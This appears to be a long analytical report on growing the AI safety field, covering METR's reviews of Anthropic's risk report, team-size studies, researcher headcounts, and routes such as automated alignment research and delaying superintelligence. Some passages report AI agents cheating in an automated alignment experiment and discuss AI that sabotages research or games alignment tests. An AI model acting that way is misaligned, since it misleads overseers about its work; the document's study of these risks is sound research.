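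METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

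The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. Their doubts apply beyond Anthropic. The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra argued in September that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies publish their models' scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests.

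If current models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, we will have less reason to think they are safe as they improve. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI will speed up its own development. METR had access to much more of the company's private data this time. It again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

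## Evidence on team size, concentration and growth

METR has only about 35 people to review the safety claims of companies like Anthropic. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wants it to be many times larger but says the obstacle is finding people, even though some of its jobs pay up to $503,000 a year. Her remarks to Business Insider appear in 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese news report.

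A funder who wants more of this work could pay to expand METR, to support several rivals to it, or to train more researchers. These choices respectively change the size of a team, the number of independent teams, and the total number of researchers. A field of a hundred people could be one institute or twenty teams of five, and in either case its members might write papers with three authors each. People often use evidence about one of these numbers to argue about another.

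The evidence consists of data on papers and software, headcounts, and the histories of particular groups. None of it can show what would happen if a funder doubled or halved the size of the AI safety field, because large teams choose different problems from small ones and promising fields attract more people. To settle the matter, someone would have to assign different numbers of researchers to several similar fields and compare the results decades later, and nobody has done this.

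### Whether small teams are more original

Much of the enthusiasm for small teams comes from *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, a 2019 article in *Nature* by Wu, Wang and Evans. They analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014 to distinguish work that replaces earlier ideas from work that builds on them, which citation counts can't do.

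They used a measure called the disruption index. Suppose a new paper cites one older paper. Later, six papers cite only the new one, two cite both, and two cite only the older one. The index is the number that cite only the new paper, minus the number that cite both, divided by the total:

(6 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.4.

A score of 1 means that later authors cite the new paper but not the work it was based on, and a score of −1 means that they always cite both.

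Average disruption scores fell steadily as teams grew. In an earlier version of the study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), single authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5 per cent for citations, but 72 per cent more likely to write one in the top 5 per cent for disruption. Part of the reason is that small teams do different kinds of research, but nearly two thirds of the effect of team size remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist and allowed for the papers' content.

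Two of their other results make the finding less useful to AI safety funders. The pattern didn't hold consistently in engineering and computer science, where researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the data left out conference papers. Most AI safety research appears at conferences or online. Among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from large government agencies, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. Wu and colleagues suggested that reviewers may prefer cautious proposals, or that a small team may feel bound to the plan it was funded to carry out. If so, a funder who wants original work from a core group has to give it freedom as well as keep it small.

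### The dispute over the index

A more basic problem is that the index depends on how many references a paper has. Suppose the new paper in the example had also cited a popular textbook. Three of the six later papers that had counted as citing only the new paper also cite the textbook, and 90 other papers cite the textbook but not the new paper. Now three papers cite the new paper but nothing on its reference list, five cite both the new paper and something on the list, and 92 cite only works on the list. The score falls from 0.4 to (3 − 5) ÷ 100, or −0.02, though the paper's ideas are the same.

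Reference lists have become much longer. The average *Nature* article had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020, according to *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024). The paper analysed 7.8 million articles and found that team size had a tiny effect, which turned positive for teams of eight or more. It also objected to the 2019 article's use of percentile rankings, because most papers score close to zero on the disruption index and a very small change in score can move a paper a long way in the ranking.

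Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that Petersen and colleagues had counted citations for only five years. Other scientists often take longer than that to notice a small team's work. They found the same positive link between team size and disruption with a five-year window, but small teams' advantage returned with a window of ten years or more.

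*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, October 2026) reopened the argument with data on 47 million papers. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were about as short as those of single authors, larger teams scored higher, whether citations were counted for two years or thirty. They also proposed a new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the scores. In the example above, the paper scores 0.4 against the older paper and 0.02 against the textbook, an average of 0.21. On this index, the average score rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

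Huang and Xie tested the new index on papers that had won Nobel Prizes and other honours. In comparisons between an honoured paper and an ordinary one, the new index ranked the honoured paper higher at least 94 per cent of the time. The old index did so between 26 and 79 per cent of the time, depending on the honour.

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, replied the same month that the new index classifies almost every important paper as disruptive. One of their examples is a 1995 paper that reported producing an exotic state of matter in sodium, soon after another team had done it in rubidium. The work earned a share of a Nobel Prize. The paper scores −0.55 on the old index, which seems right for work that extended a recent discovery, but +0.61 on the new one. The old index gave negative scores to 107 Nobel papers, and the new one gave positive scores to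 106 of them. This is partly because the score for a paper and one of its references can't be negative if the reference has fewer than half as many citations as the paper. A long list of little-cited references therefore raises the average, and larger teams have longer reference lists.

This is a serious flaw in the new index, but the reply gives less support to the claim that small teams are more original. Among papers with equally long reference lists, Lin and colleagues found that teams were more likely than single authors to produce work with scores in the most negative 5 per cent. That supports the view that large teams do more of the work that builds on earlier ideas, but it doesn't show that small teams do more of the work that replaces them. The relationship between team size and originality also changes direction with the choice of index, so it is a poor basis for choosing the size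 of a safety team. These studies measure team size by the number of authors on a paper, so they can't show how large an institute or a field should be.

### Brooks's law and fast growth

Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. He later concluded from that experience that adding people to a late software project makes it later, though he admitted that this rule was greatly oversimplified.

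Suppose three programmers have four months to do a job estimated at twelve person-months. The first quarter of the job takes them two months instead of one. Nine person-months of work remain with two months to go, so the manager hires two more people. One of the original three spends the next month training them, while the other two complete two person-months of work. At the end of that month, seven person-months remain, and five people have one month to do them. They also have to divide the work again and do more testing. Brooks expected them to finish about as late as the original three would have alone.

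Adding people to a team takes time for training and communication. Three people form three pairs who may need to talk, ten people form 45, and a hundred form 4,950. Some work also has to be done in order, which Ord calls serial depth.

Brooks thought a small team could be too slow for a very large project. OS/360 took about 5,000 person-years. Even if ten excellent programmers were seven times as productive as ordinary ones, and working in such a small team made them another seven times as productive, they would have needed ten years, and by then the system might have been obsolete.

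Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, tested a version of the rule on 201 open-source software projects with more than 100,000 developers. After allowing for how the developers worked together, they found that when a team doubled in size, each member's output tended to fall by 22 to 30 per cent. The team's total output would still rise by 40 to 56 per cent. Some other studies of similar data have found that each person produces more in a larger team. Gote and colleagues attribute the disagreement to poor data and choices of method. All of these studies measure how much code people change, which is a poor guide to how much progress researchers make on a hard problem.

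An interpretability group in London can usually work without daily updates from a group in Berkeley, so communication should limit a field less than it limits a team. Training is a more serious limit. MATS Research, which runs a training programme for new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that organisations were turning away promising candidates because they lacked senior researchers to supervise them. AI was making the shortage worse by raising the standard new people had to meet.

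Suppose every researcher trains two newcomers over two years, the newcomers can then train others, and nobody leaves. The field would triple every two years, growing from twelve people to 972 in eight years, or from a hundred to 900 in four. On these assumptions, starting at the upper end of Hanson's range of ten to a hundred people saves about four years over starting at the lower end, which could be decisive if the warning is short. But the assumptions are generous, since they require the field to grow by 73 per cent a year, many good researchers are poor teachers, and people who spend their time teaching do less research.

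### How many people work on AI safety

The field has grown much more slowly than that. The number of full-time technical safety researchers rose by about 21 per cent a year between 2010 and 2025, close to the slow, steady growth that Kaufman recommended. There were roughly 300 in 2022 and 620 in September 2025. The number of people working on policy, advocacy and other non-technical questions rose from 100 in 2022 to about 490 in 2025.

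The 2025 figures come from a list of organisations found through web searches and an AI research tool. The list's compiler then visited each organisation's website and estimated how many of its staff worked on safety. Sorting the entries by employer gives approximately the following:

| Employer | Technical research | Policy and other work |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI companies | 90 | 20 |
| Governments | 50 | 90 |
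| Universities | 130 | 50 |
| Independent institutes and smaller companies | 350 | 330 |

These numbers are rough. Apart Research is on the technical list twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A researcher at a Berkeley centre listed with 10 people thought 18 was closer. Someone at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 guessed that only about a quarter of them worked on the risks in question. The list also leaves out many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety without calling it that.

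The figures for companies are probably much too low. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a newspaper column from March, roughly estimates the number of safety staff at the leading AI companies. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports Olson's total as about 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent of their more than 11,000 employees. About 200 were at OpenAI, which has only 15 technical researchers on the 2025 list. Some of the difference must come from whom each count includes, since a person who stops a chatbot from giving medical advice may or may not count as a safety researcher. Replacing the older figures for these companies with Olson's would bring the total to about 900 technical researchers, with roughly 40 per cent at large AI companies instead of 15 per cent.

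A fuller count may be coming. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026) contains notes by a contractor who spent several weeks in the spring trying to count the whole field for MATS. The contractor found that xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek had almost no safety staff. Some people were easy to count more than once because they held senior positions at several organisations, often because they had funded them. This overlap also means there are fewer independent teams than organisations. If one donor funds and advises five institutes, the institutes may well share that donor's mistakes.

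### Reasons to concentrate and reasons to spread out

People who work closely together can share ideas that aren't ready to publish. In a group of ten, everyone can know what the others are doing and why. A newcomer hears about failed approaches that nobody wrote up. Brooks valued this kind of closeness in software, where he thought a design should come from a few minds even if many people help to build it.

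A small group can also hire selectively. Brooks cited a study of experienced programmers in which the best were about ten times as productive as the worst. If safety researchers differ as much, a funder who doubles the field by lowering the standard for entry may gain very little. The contractor who counted the field found many websites that people had started enthusiastically and then abandoned.

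Small groups can also keep secrets more easily. Szilard and his friends kept two important results out of print in 1940, which they could hardly have done if hundreds of laboratories had been measuring the same things. But outsiders know almost nothing about the research at Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. It has raised $3 billion and has an estimated 50 employees, and when the contractor looked in 2026, it had published only a 217-word statement and a link for job applicants.

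The main argument for spreading out is that nobody knows which approach will work. Suppose there are ten approaches, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. If ten teams each try a different one, and their chances are independent, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If all ten try the same approach, and whatever makes it fail for one team makes it fail for all, the chance stays at 10 per cent. In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, James Evans, who co-wrote the 2019 article, says he thinks science funders should behave like venture capitalists and pay for many small, largely separate efforts, most of which will fail. This advice doesn't depend on the disputed index, because it follows from being unable to predict which efforts will succeed.

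The early history of AI safety also supports spreading research across teams. If MIRI's leaders had directed the whole field in 2016, researchers might have taken up learning from human preferences later or not at all.

Separate teams can also check each other's work, as rival cryptographers did in NIST's competition. But each team needs at least one person able to lead it, and so few senior researchers are available that a funder who creates twenty new groups may get twenty weak ones. Three or four capable groups with different ideas and sources of money would get much of the benefit of having separate teams.

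### Two groups that ended in 2024

A group can also end for reasons unrelated to its research. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom and Ord worked, closed in April 2024 after 19 years. According to the institute, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had stopped it from hiring or raising money since 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. More donations couldn't have prevented the closure, because the university controlled whom the institute could employ.

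Some of the institute's work survived because people had already moved it elsewhere. The Centre for the Governance of AI began at the institute, became independent in 2021, and had about 40 people by 2025.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. The company set it up in July 2023 under Sutskever and Jan Leike, gave it four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and within days OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike said publicly that safety had come second to new products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He joined Anthropic later that month to continue the same kind of research. Lazzaro (2024) wrote in *Fortune* that growing distrust of OpenAI might be helping Anthropic attract researchers.

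Olson's figure of about 200 people suggests that OpenAI continued some of its safety research. But the company ended a four-year plan after ten months, and the team had no money or computers of its own to continue the work. A company can give researchers access to the newest models and far more computing power than a charity can afford, but it can take these away whenever its priorities change.

These are only two cases, and they attracted attention because they ended badly. Of the 70 entries on the 2025 list of technical groups, three had closed, all in 2024: the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI's mathematical research group and a small group at New York University. That rate is low, but someone searching the web in 2025 would easily miss groups that had disappeared years earlier. The Superalignment team isn't among the three because OpenAI is a single entry on the list.

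Even a low closure rate matters over the long periods Hanson has in mind. A group with a 3 per cent chance of closing each year has a 54 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. If three such groups have different hosts and funders, the chance that at least one lasts that long is 90 per cent. The survivor could also hire people from the groups that closed, as Anthropic hired Leike. In 2005, the closure of one institute could have ended much of the field, because almost nobody else was hiring AI safety researchers.

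## Proposals and experiments on solving the problem with later technologies

A research group that lasts for decades may get tools that make its work much easier. Some people think that nobody can make advanced AI safe without technology that doesn't exist yet. The main candidates are ways to produce people more intelligent than anyone alive today, computer copies of human brains, and AI that does the safety research itself. These would arrive at very different times, so a core group would have to prepare for each differently.

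### More intelligent people

MIRI comes closer than most to saying that the work can't be finished with current methods. Its 2025 statement *The Problem* argues that developers have no reliable way to give an AI a particular goal or check which goals it has. It adds that many difficulties would first appear in systems too powerful to experiment on safely, so developers would have to solve them on the first attempt. MIRI believes that safer ways of building AI exist in principle but sees no realistic hope of finding them soon.

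Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI therefore want a ban on advanced AI with no end date. Bostrom notes that they still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, and suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help the world through it. A commenter on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence, wrote that people today might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. Hanson uses a similar example, about the year 1000, to argue for waiting until the technology arrives, but the commenter would hold AI back until people are clever enough to deal with it.

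The simplest method is embryo selection. Doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body, and a laboratory reads each embryo's DNA. Thousands of genetic variants each correlate slightly with intelligence, so the laboratory can add up their effects into a score for each embryo, and the parents can choose the embryo with the highest score.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2014 how much embryo selection could raise IQ. They assumed that the relevant genetic differences between embryos of the same parents have a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so selecting it would raise IQ by about 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5). Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain.

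| Embryos to choose from | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 |

These figures assume that geneticists can predict the genetic differences perfectly. Shai Carmi of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and his colleagues calculated in 2019 that, with the scores available then, choosing the best of ten embryos would add only about 2.5 points.

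Even the full 11.5 points would do little for AI safety. If IQ follows the usual bell curve, about one person in 740 scores 145 or more. Raising the average by 11.5 points would make that about one in 78, so 10,000 selected children would include about 128 people at that level, compared with 13 or 14 otherwise. But on the same curve, nearly 11 million of the world's eight billion people are already at that level, and hardly any of them work on AI safety. Recruiting a hundred of them would be much quicker than raising a hundred more.

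The argument for this route therefore depends on producing people far outside the present range. Shulman and Bostrom described a method in which a laboratory would grow eggs and sperm from the cells of a selected embryo, combine them, and select again from the resulting embryos. They estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos in each round might add as many as 65 IQ points after five rounds and 130 after ten. Biologists have grown working eggs from mouse stem cells, but they would have to make every step safe in humans before anyone could responsibly use the method.

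One commenter on *AI 2040* thought that changing the genes passed on to children could very likely add 30 IQ points and fairly likely add 45 to 90, though the gains might level off as more genes were changed. Another commenter, kman, called an essay he had co-written on editing adults' genes "very overly optimistic", but thought that changes made before birth would quite probably work within a couple of decades.

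Time is the greater obstacle. A child born in 2030 would start research around 2055. On Ord's median forecast, transformative AI would arrive when the child was eight. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives human-level AI roughly an even chance of arriving by the late 2050s, so the child's chance of starting work before then would be little better than even. If scientists need another twenty years to perfect the method, the first such researchers would start in about 2075. Only people with timelines as long as Hanson's can expect these researchers to have decades to work.

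Making people more intelligent might not help. An *AI 2040* author pointed out that many very intelligent people already work for the companies racing to build superintelligence, and that enhanced people might race faster. The commenter who wanted enhancement replied that most enhanced people would probably want to stop the race.

The work of a core group that relied on this route would depend on how much present-day researchers can achieve themselves. If they are as unable to solve the problem as the ancient Greeks would have been, their results hardly matter, and they should mainly record what they have tried and train successors for several decades. If cleverer people would only make the work faster, the group can do the research now without depending on any help that arrives from 2055 onwards.

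### Emulated brains

A brain emulation is a computer model of a person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person did. An emulated scientist would not have to grow up first, and engineers could make many copies of her and run them faster than a living brain. To build an emulation, engineers would have to map a brain's neurons and their connections, find out how each neuron responds to signals, and have enough computing power to run the model.

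Scientists have made the most progress in mapping the brain's wiring. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, with about 500 million connections, and recordings of activity in many of its neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as a fruit fly's.

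A wiring diagram also doesn't show exactly how each neuron behaves or how its connections change as the brain learns. A commenter on *AI 2040* admired the mapping work of the research organisation E11 Bio but thought reproducing the neurons' behaviour was the real difficulty. The commenter also considered emulation much riskier than other kinds of enhancement. One danger is that engineers could use partial knowledge of the brain to build a brain-like AI before anyone could copy a whole person.

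Nobody can reliably predict when the first human emulation will arrive, and a core group can do little to speed it up. AI that accelerates neuroscience might bring it closer, but by then AI could probably help with safety research directly.

### AI agents on a safety problem

AI already does some safety research, unlike enhanced or emulated people. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported an experiment on a small version of a central problem: how people can supervise AI more capable than they are.

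In the experiment, a weak language model stood in for human supervisors and a stronger one for the advanced AI. The weak model labelled examples, often wrongly, and the strong model learned from those labels. Suppose the weak model is right 60 per cent of the time and the strong model would be right 80 per cent of the time after learning from perfect labels. If the strong model reaches 70 per cent with the weak model's labels, it has recovered half of the gap and scores 0.5.

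Two researchers spent seven days improving four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, with the existing methods to start from. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results through a forum, and their best method scored 0.97. Their 800 agent-hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

The agents did much better when each started from a different vague suggestion. Without these suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas, though they still scored almost three times as high as the researchers. Separate human teams also provide a variety of approaches, which helps when nobody knows which one will work, but giving nine agents different instructions costs far less than founding nine institutes.

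The results didn't always carry over to other settings. The best method, developed on chat examples, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. Another worked on mathematics but made programming worse. Wen, Qiu and colleagues' technical account of the experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, also describes a trial of one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model. The method improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been chance. In another experiment in August, AI agents looked for ways to make a model less deceptive, and their best method still worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

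Some agents tried to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model to choose that answer instead of learning from the weak model. Another ran the computer programs it was supposed to judge and read off the answers. The researchers caught and disqualified these attempts. But they had chosen this problem because a single number measures success, and Anthropic warns that most alignment problems are less neat.

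### Tests against human experts

Two researchers spending a week on a problem is a fairly low standard. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI with 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It used eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. A model or a person designed the experiments, and the same separate AI wrote the code and ran them in every case. Each attempt could use one powerful chip for up to 40 hours.

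At least two experts tried each task, and the models were compared with the best expert attempt. If that expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average, so it needed about 17 hours of computing to match an expert's 40. An attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

Because there were only eight tasks, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident about the trend, in which the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

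The models still had weaknesses. The best experts measured how much a result varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, but a model called Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component that was new to the research literature, though none of the experts' submissions had one either.

A more serious limit for safety research is that everyone knew how Jaffe and Sherburn would score the work. When they hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54 times. Four tasks are too few to be sure the drop is real, and the experts in the comparison had been able to see their scores. Jaffe and Sherburn also gave every researcher a problem to solve, so the test doesn't measure whether AI can choose one worth solving.

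The skills that help AI with safety work also speed up the development of more powerful AI, which will probably shorten the time available for that work. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into one of the AI Futures Project's forecasting models, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, since real AI research uses far more computing power and has less convenient goals.

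### Research that is hard to check

Experiments cannot quickly score a forecast of how a future AI will behave, or fully settle whether a present one intends to deceive people. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which is unrelated to *TasteVal*, tests this kind of judgement in AI models by having them pick the better of two proposals for safety research.

An AI wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt confident and the scores were well apart. They estimate that another human researcher would agree with the choice of the better proposal 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed on about 55 pairs (60 per cent), compared with the 46 expected by chance. With so few pairs, the model's true rate could be about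 ten percentage points higher or lower.

The researchers also had trouble with the task. Before the discussions, their estimated agreement was 53 per cent, hardly better than chance. Some had misread a proposal, but others disagreed about whether a technique would work. If experts can't agree on which research is promising, agreement with them is a poor measure of whether an AI is right. A model trained to get their approval might learn the field's habits, including its mistakes.

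In a discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators wrote that it was unclear how well progress on one hard-to-check task would carry over to others, and that models would probably be much stronger already if it carried over easily.

A core group can start working on these problems now. Wen and colleagues argue that once AI can propose and test ideas easily, the difficult part is designing tests that measure the right thing and agents can't cheat. People who have spent years on the subject are better placed to design such tests than people who join when the agents are ready. This work is also useful if human-level AI comes late, since researchers can improve their tests on each new generation of models.

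### Whether people can safely hand over the work

In 2025, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, examined whether people could safely automate alignment research. He thought they had a real chance, and that automation might be essential because unaided human researchers may not keep up once AI starts improving very fast.

Carlsmith distinguished kinds of research by how easily people can check the results. Research that aims to raise a number, as the work by Anthropic's agents did, is the easiest to check. Ordinary experimental science is harder, but other people can repeat an experiment or look for flaws in it. Conceptual research is the hardest. For example, researchers have to judge whether a method that controls present systems will still work on an AI that could take over, because they can't safely test it on one.

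He worried that people might accept bad conceptual research because it looked convincing. An AI with hidden aims could also do poor work on purpose, or sabotage the research without its supervisors noticing. Even with trustworthy AI, developers might give the work too little time or computing power.

His main hope was to begin with experiments, where AI could help people develop better ways to detect deception, understand a model's internal workings and supervise its output. If these methods worked, people would have more reason to trust AI with conceptual questions. This order is sensible only if experimental methods can reveal hidden aims, and METR's review of Anthropic's risk report found the evidence from such methods still too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence.

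The order in which AI acquires its skills could cause a further problem. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the AI Futures Project would hand safety research over to AI only once AI can automate both AI development and technical safety work. If the safety work requires conceptual research and AI is comparatively bad at it, AI may have sped up its own development enormously before the handover.

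If AI becomes good at safety research only late, waiting for it would be dangerous, because people would have to start checking its work during the rushed last stage that Byrnes describes. Waiting is much safer if AI gets good at this research early. Experiments so far suggest that AI is further ahead on work with a clear score than on judging research proposals, which is a reason to keep people working on the conceptual questions.

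### Theory for AI to finish

Unfinished human research may also be useful to AI. The April 2025 essay *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people should start theoretical work that would take them decades to finish, even if they expect powerful AI within a few years. They could give the incomplete theory to AI and ask it to continue. Without such work, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

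The argument for working on AI safety now can't rest on saving time, because a later AI could do the same research much faster. Suppose a theory needs 30 years of human work, and people have done five when an AI arrives that works 50 times as fast. The AI finishes the remaining 25 years of work in six months. If people had done nothing, it would have needed a little over seven months. Five years of human effort would therefore have saved about five weeks, as one would expect from the wait calculation.

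Those five years are much more useful if they help guide the AI's research. People who have worked on a theory may know which question matters, which approaches failed, and how to recognise a good answer. The finding that models are worse than researchers at choosing between proposals gives this argument some support. But the researchers also disagreed with each other, which shows that human guidance can be poor too.

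One commenter on the essay thought that short timelines still cut the practical value of such research to about a tenth, because long-term theory takes time away from work on systems that companies are about to release. Commenters also objected that a mistaken theory could lead AI in the wrong direction, and that people who enjoy the theory have an obvious motive for believing that somebody will finish it.

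Another commenter doubted that anyone would ask AI to continue unpopular research. If AI companies use most of their computing power for their own projects, their leaders will decide which theories the agents work on. Researchers would then need to persuade those leaders of a theory's value in advance. Someone else replied that companies will keep selling access to their best models, so outsiders can use AI to research whatever they like. This is mostly true now, but it would change if companies kept their strongest systems to themselves.

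AI's successes in mathematics suggest what kind of unfinished theory would be most useful. The Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge proved with Claude in November 2026, had an exact statement, and a computer could check every step of the proof. Many problems in AI safety have no exact statement. A core group that turned a vague worry into an exact question would give AI the kind of problem it already solves well, and mathematicians have posed such questions for centuries without AI. Choosing the right question would still be difficult, because a computer can check that a proof is valid but not that the theorem describes the real danger.

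A few kinds of work will take a long time however capable AI becomes. One commenter gave the example of research into ageing, which requires following people for many years. AI could analyse the records in an afternoon, but only if someone had started collecting them years earlier.

### Putting off superintelligence until 2040

If the tools will come too late, governments could try to delay superintelligence. *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends that the United States and China agree to delay it by about ten years. In the project's scenario, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. Axios' *First look* quotes one of the authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, as saying that a delay "gives society more time to prepare".

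Under the main plan, called Plan A, companies in several countries would continue developing AI slowly, and each side would check that the other kept to the agreement. The companies would publish everything about their work except the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), so that outsiders could examine their safety claims. Progress would come mostly from more computing power. Its proponents expect companies to invest less in new algorithms if they have to share them with rivals, and count this as an advantage. Each side would also be able to destroy the other's chips if the deal broke down.

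According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy would still roughly double every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. But safety researchers would have years to work with AI of about human level, which might be long enough for AI to help with conceptual problems and for people to check the results. They would also have time to recruit. If technical safety research kept growing at its past rate of 21 per cent a year, it would be almost seven times as large in ten years.

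The delay would be much too short for embryo selection, because a child born in 2030 would be ten when the delay ended. *AI 2040* describes a longer alternative, Plan S, which would stop AI development for more than 25 years, according to one commenter. That could be long enough for embryo selection, and the commenter thought human enhancement was the best use of the extra time.

Readers also disagreed about what governments should restrict. One feared that researchers would find an algorithm so efficient that a superintelligence could run on ordinary computers, and wanted limits on publishing and teaching AI research. One of the authors replied that such limits would make it harder for the public to assess the risks. Another reader proposed dismantling the factories that make advanced chips. If the agreement then failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and catch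 up. The author thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but pointed out that a secret project with 100,000 chips would give its owner a larger advantage if nobody else had any.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter treaty, also led by the United States and China. It would limit the computing power used to train an AI, restrict dangerous research and track AI chips. People would keep access to current, safe applications. The halt would have no fixed end date and would last until development could continue without catastrophic risk.

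### The cost of delay

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and a controllable superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asks how long people should wait to build one if they care only about those alive now.

In Bostrom's simplest case, a person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If launching it has a chance x of killing everyone, a launch gives a longer life on average when

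(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. But the calculation compares launching now with never launching. If safety research lowers the risk each year, people may do better to wait, though some will die in the meantime. The table lists some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for different starting risks.

| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
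|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the second row, people launch when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent, whatever the initial risk. Another year of research would lower it by about 2 percentage points. During that year, about 2.5 per cent of people would die of other causes, and most of them would have lived to benefit from a successful launch. The two effects roughly cancel out, so waiting longer has no net benefit in the model.

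The model allows a 19 per cent chance of human extinction, which many people would think monstrous, because it leaves out everyone who might be born later. Bostrom says he left future generations for later work, and he mentions his earlier argument that very long delays can be worthwhile if those generations count. The result also depends on superintelligence making people live for many centuries. If it only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk in the simplest case would fall from 97 to 33 per cent.

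Bostrom's more detailed model assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system. In one version, the remaining risk falls by 5 per cent a year beforehand. Once the system is finished, the risk falls at 70 per cent a year for about four months, then at 25 per cent a year for the next twelve. Those 16 months cut the risk almost in half, as much as nearly 13 years of the earlier research would. This puts Hanson's case for waiting into numbers, but Bostrom chose the rates as illustrations, not measurements. If people can't tell whether research on the finished system has succeeded, the real gain could be much smaller.

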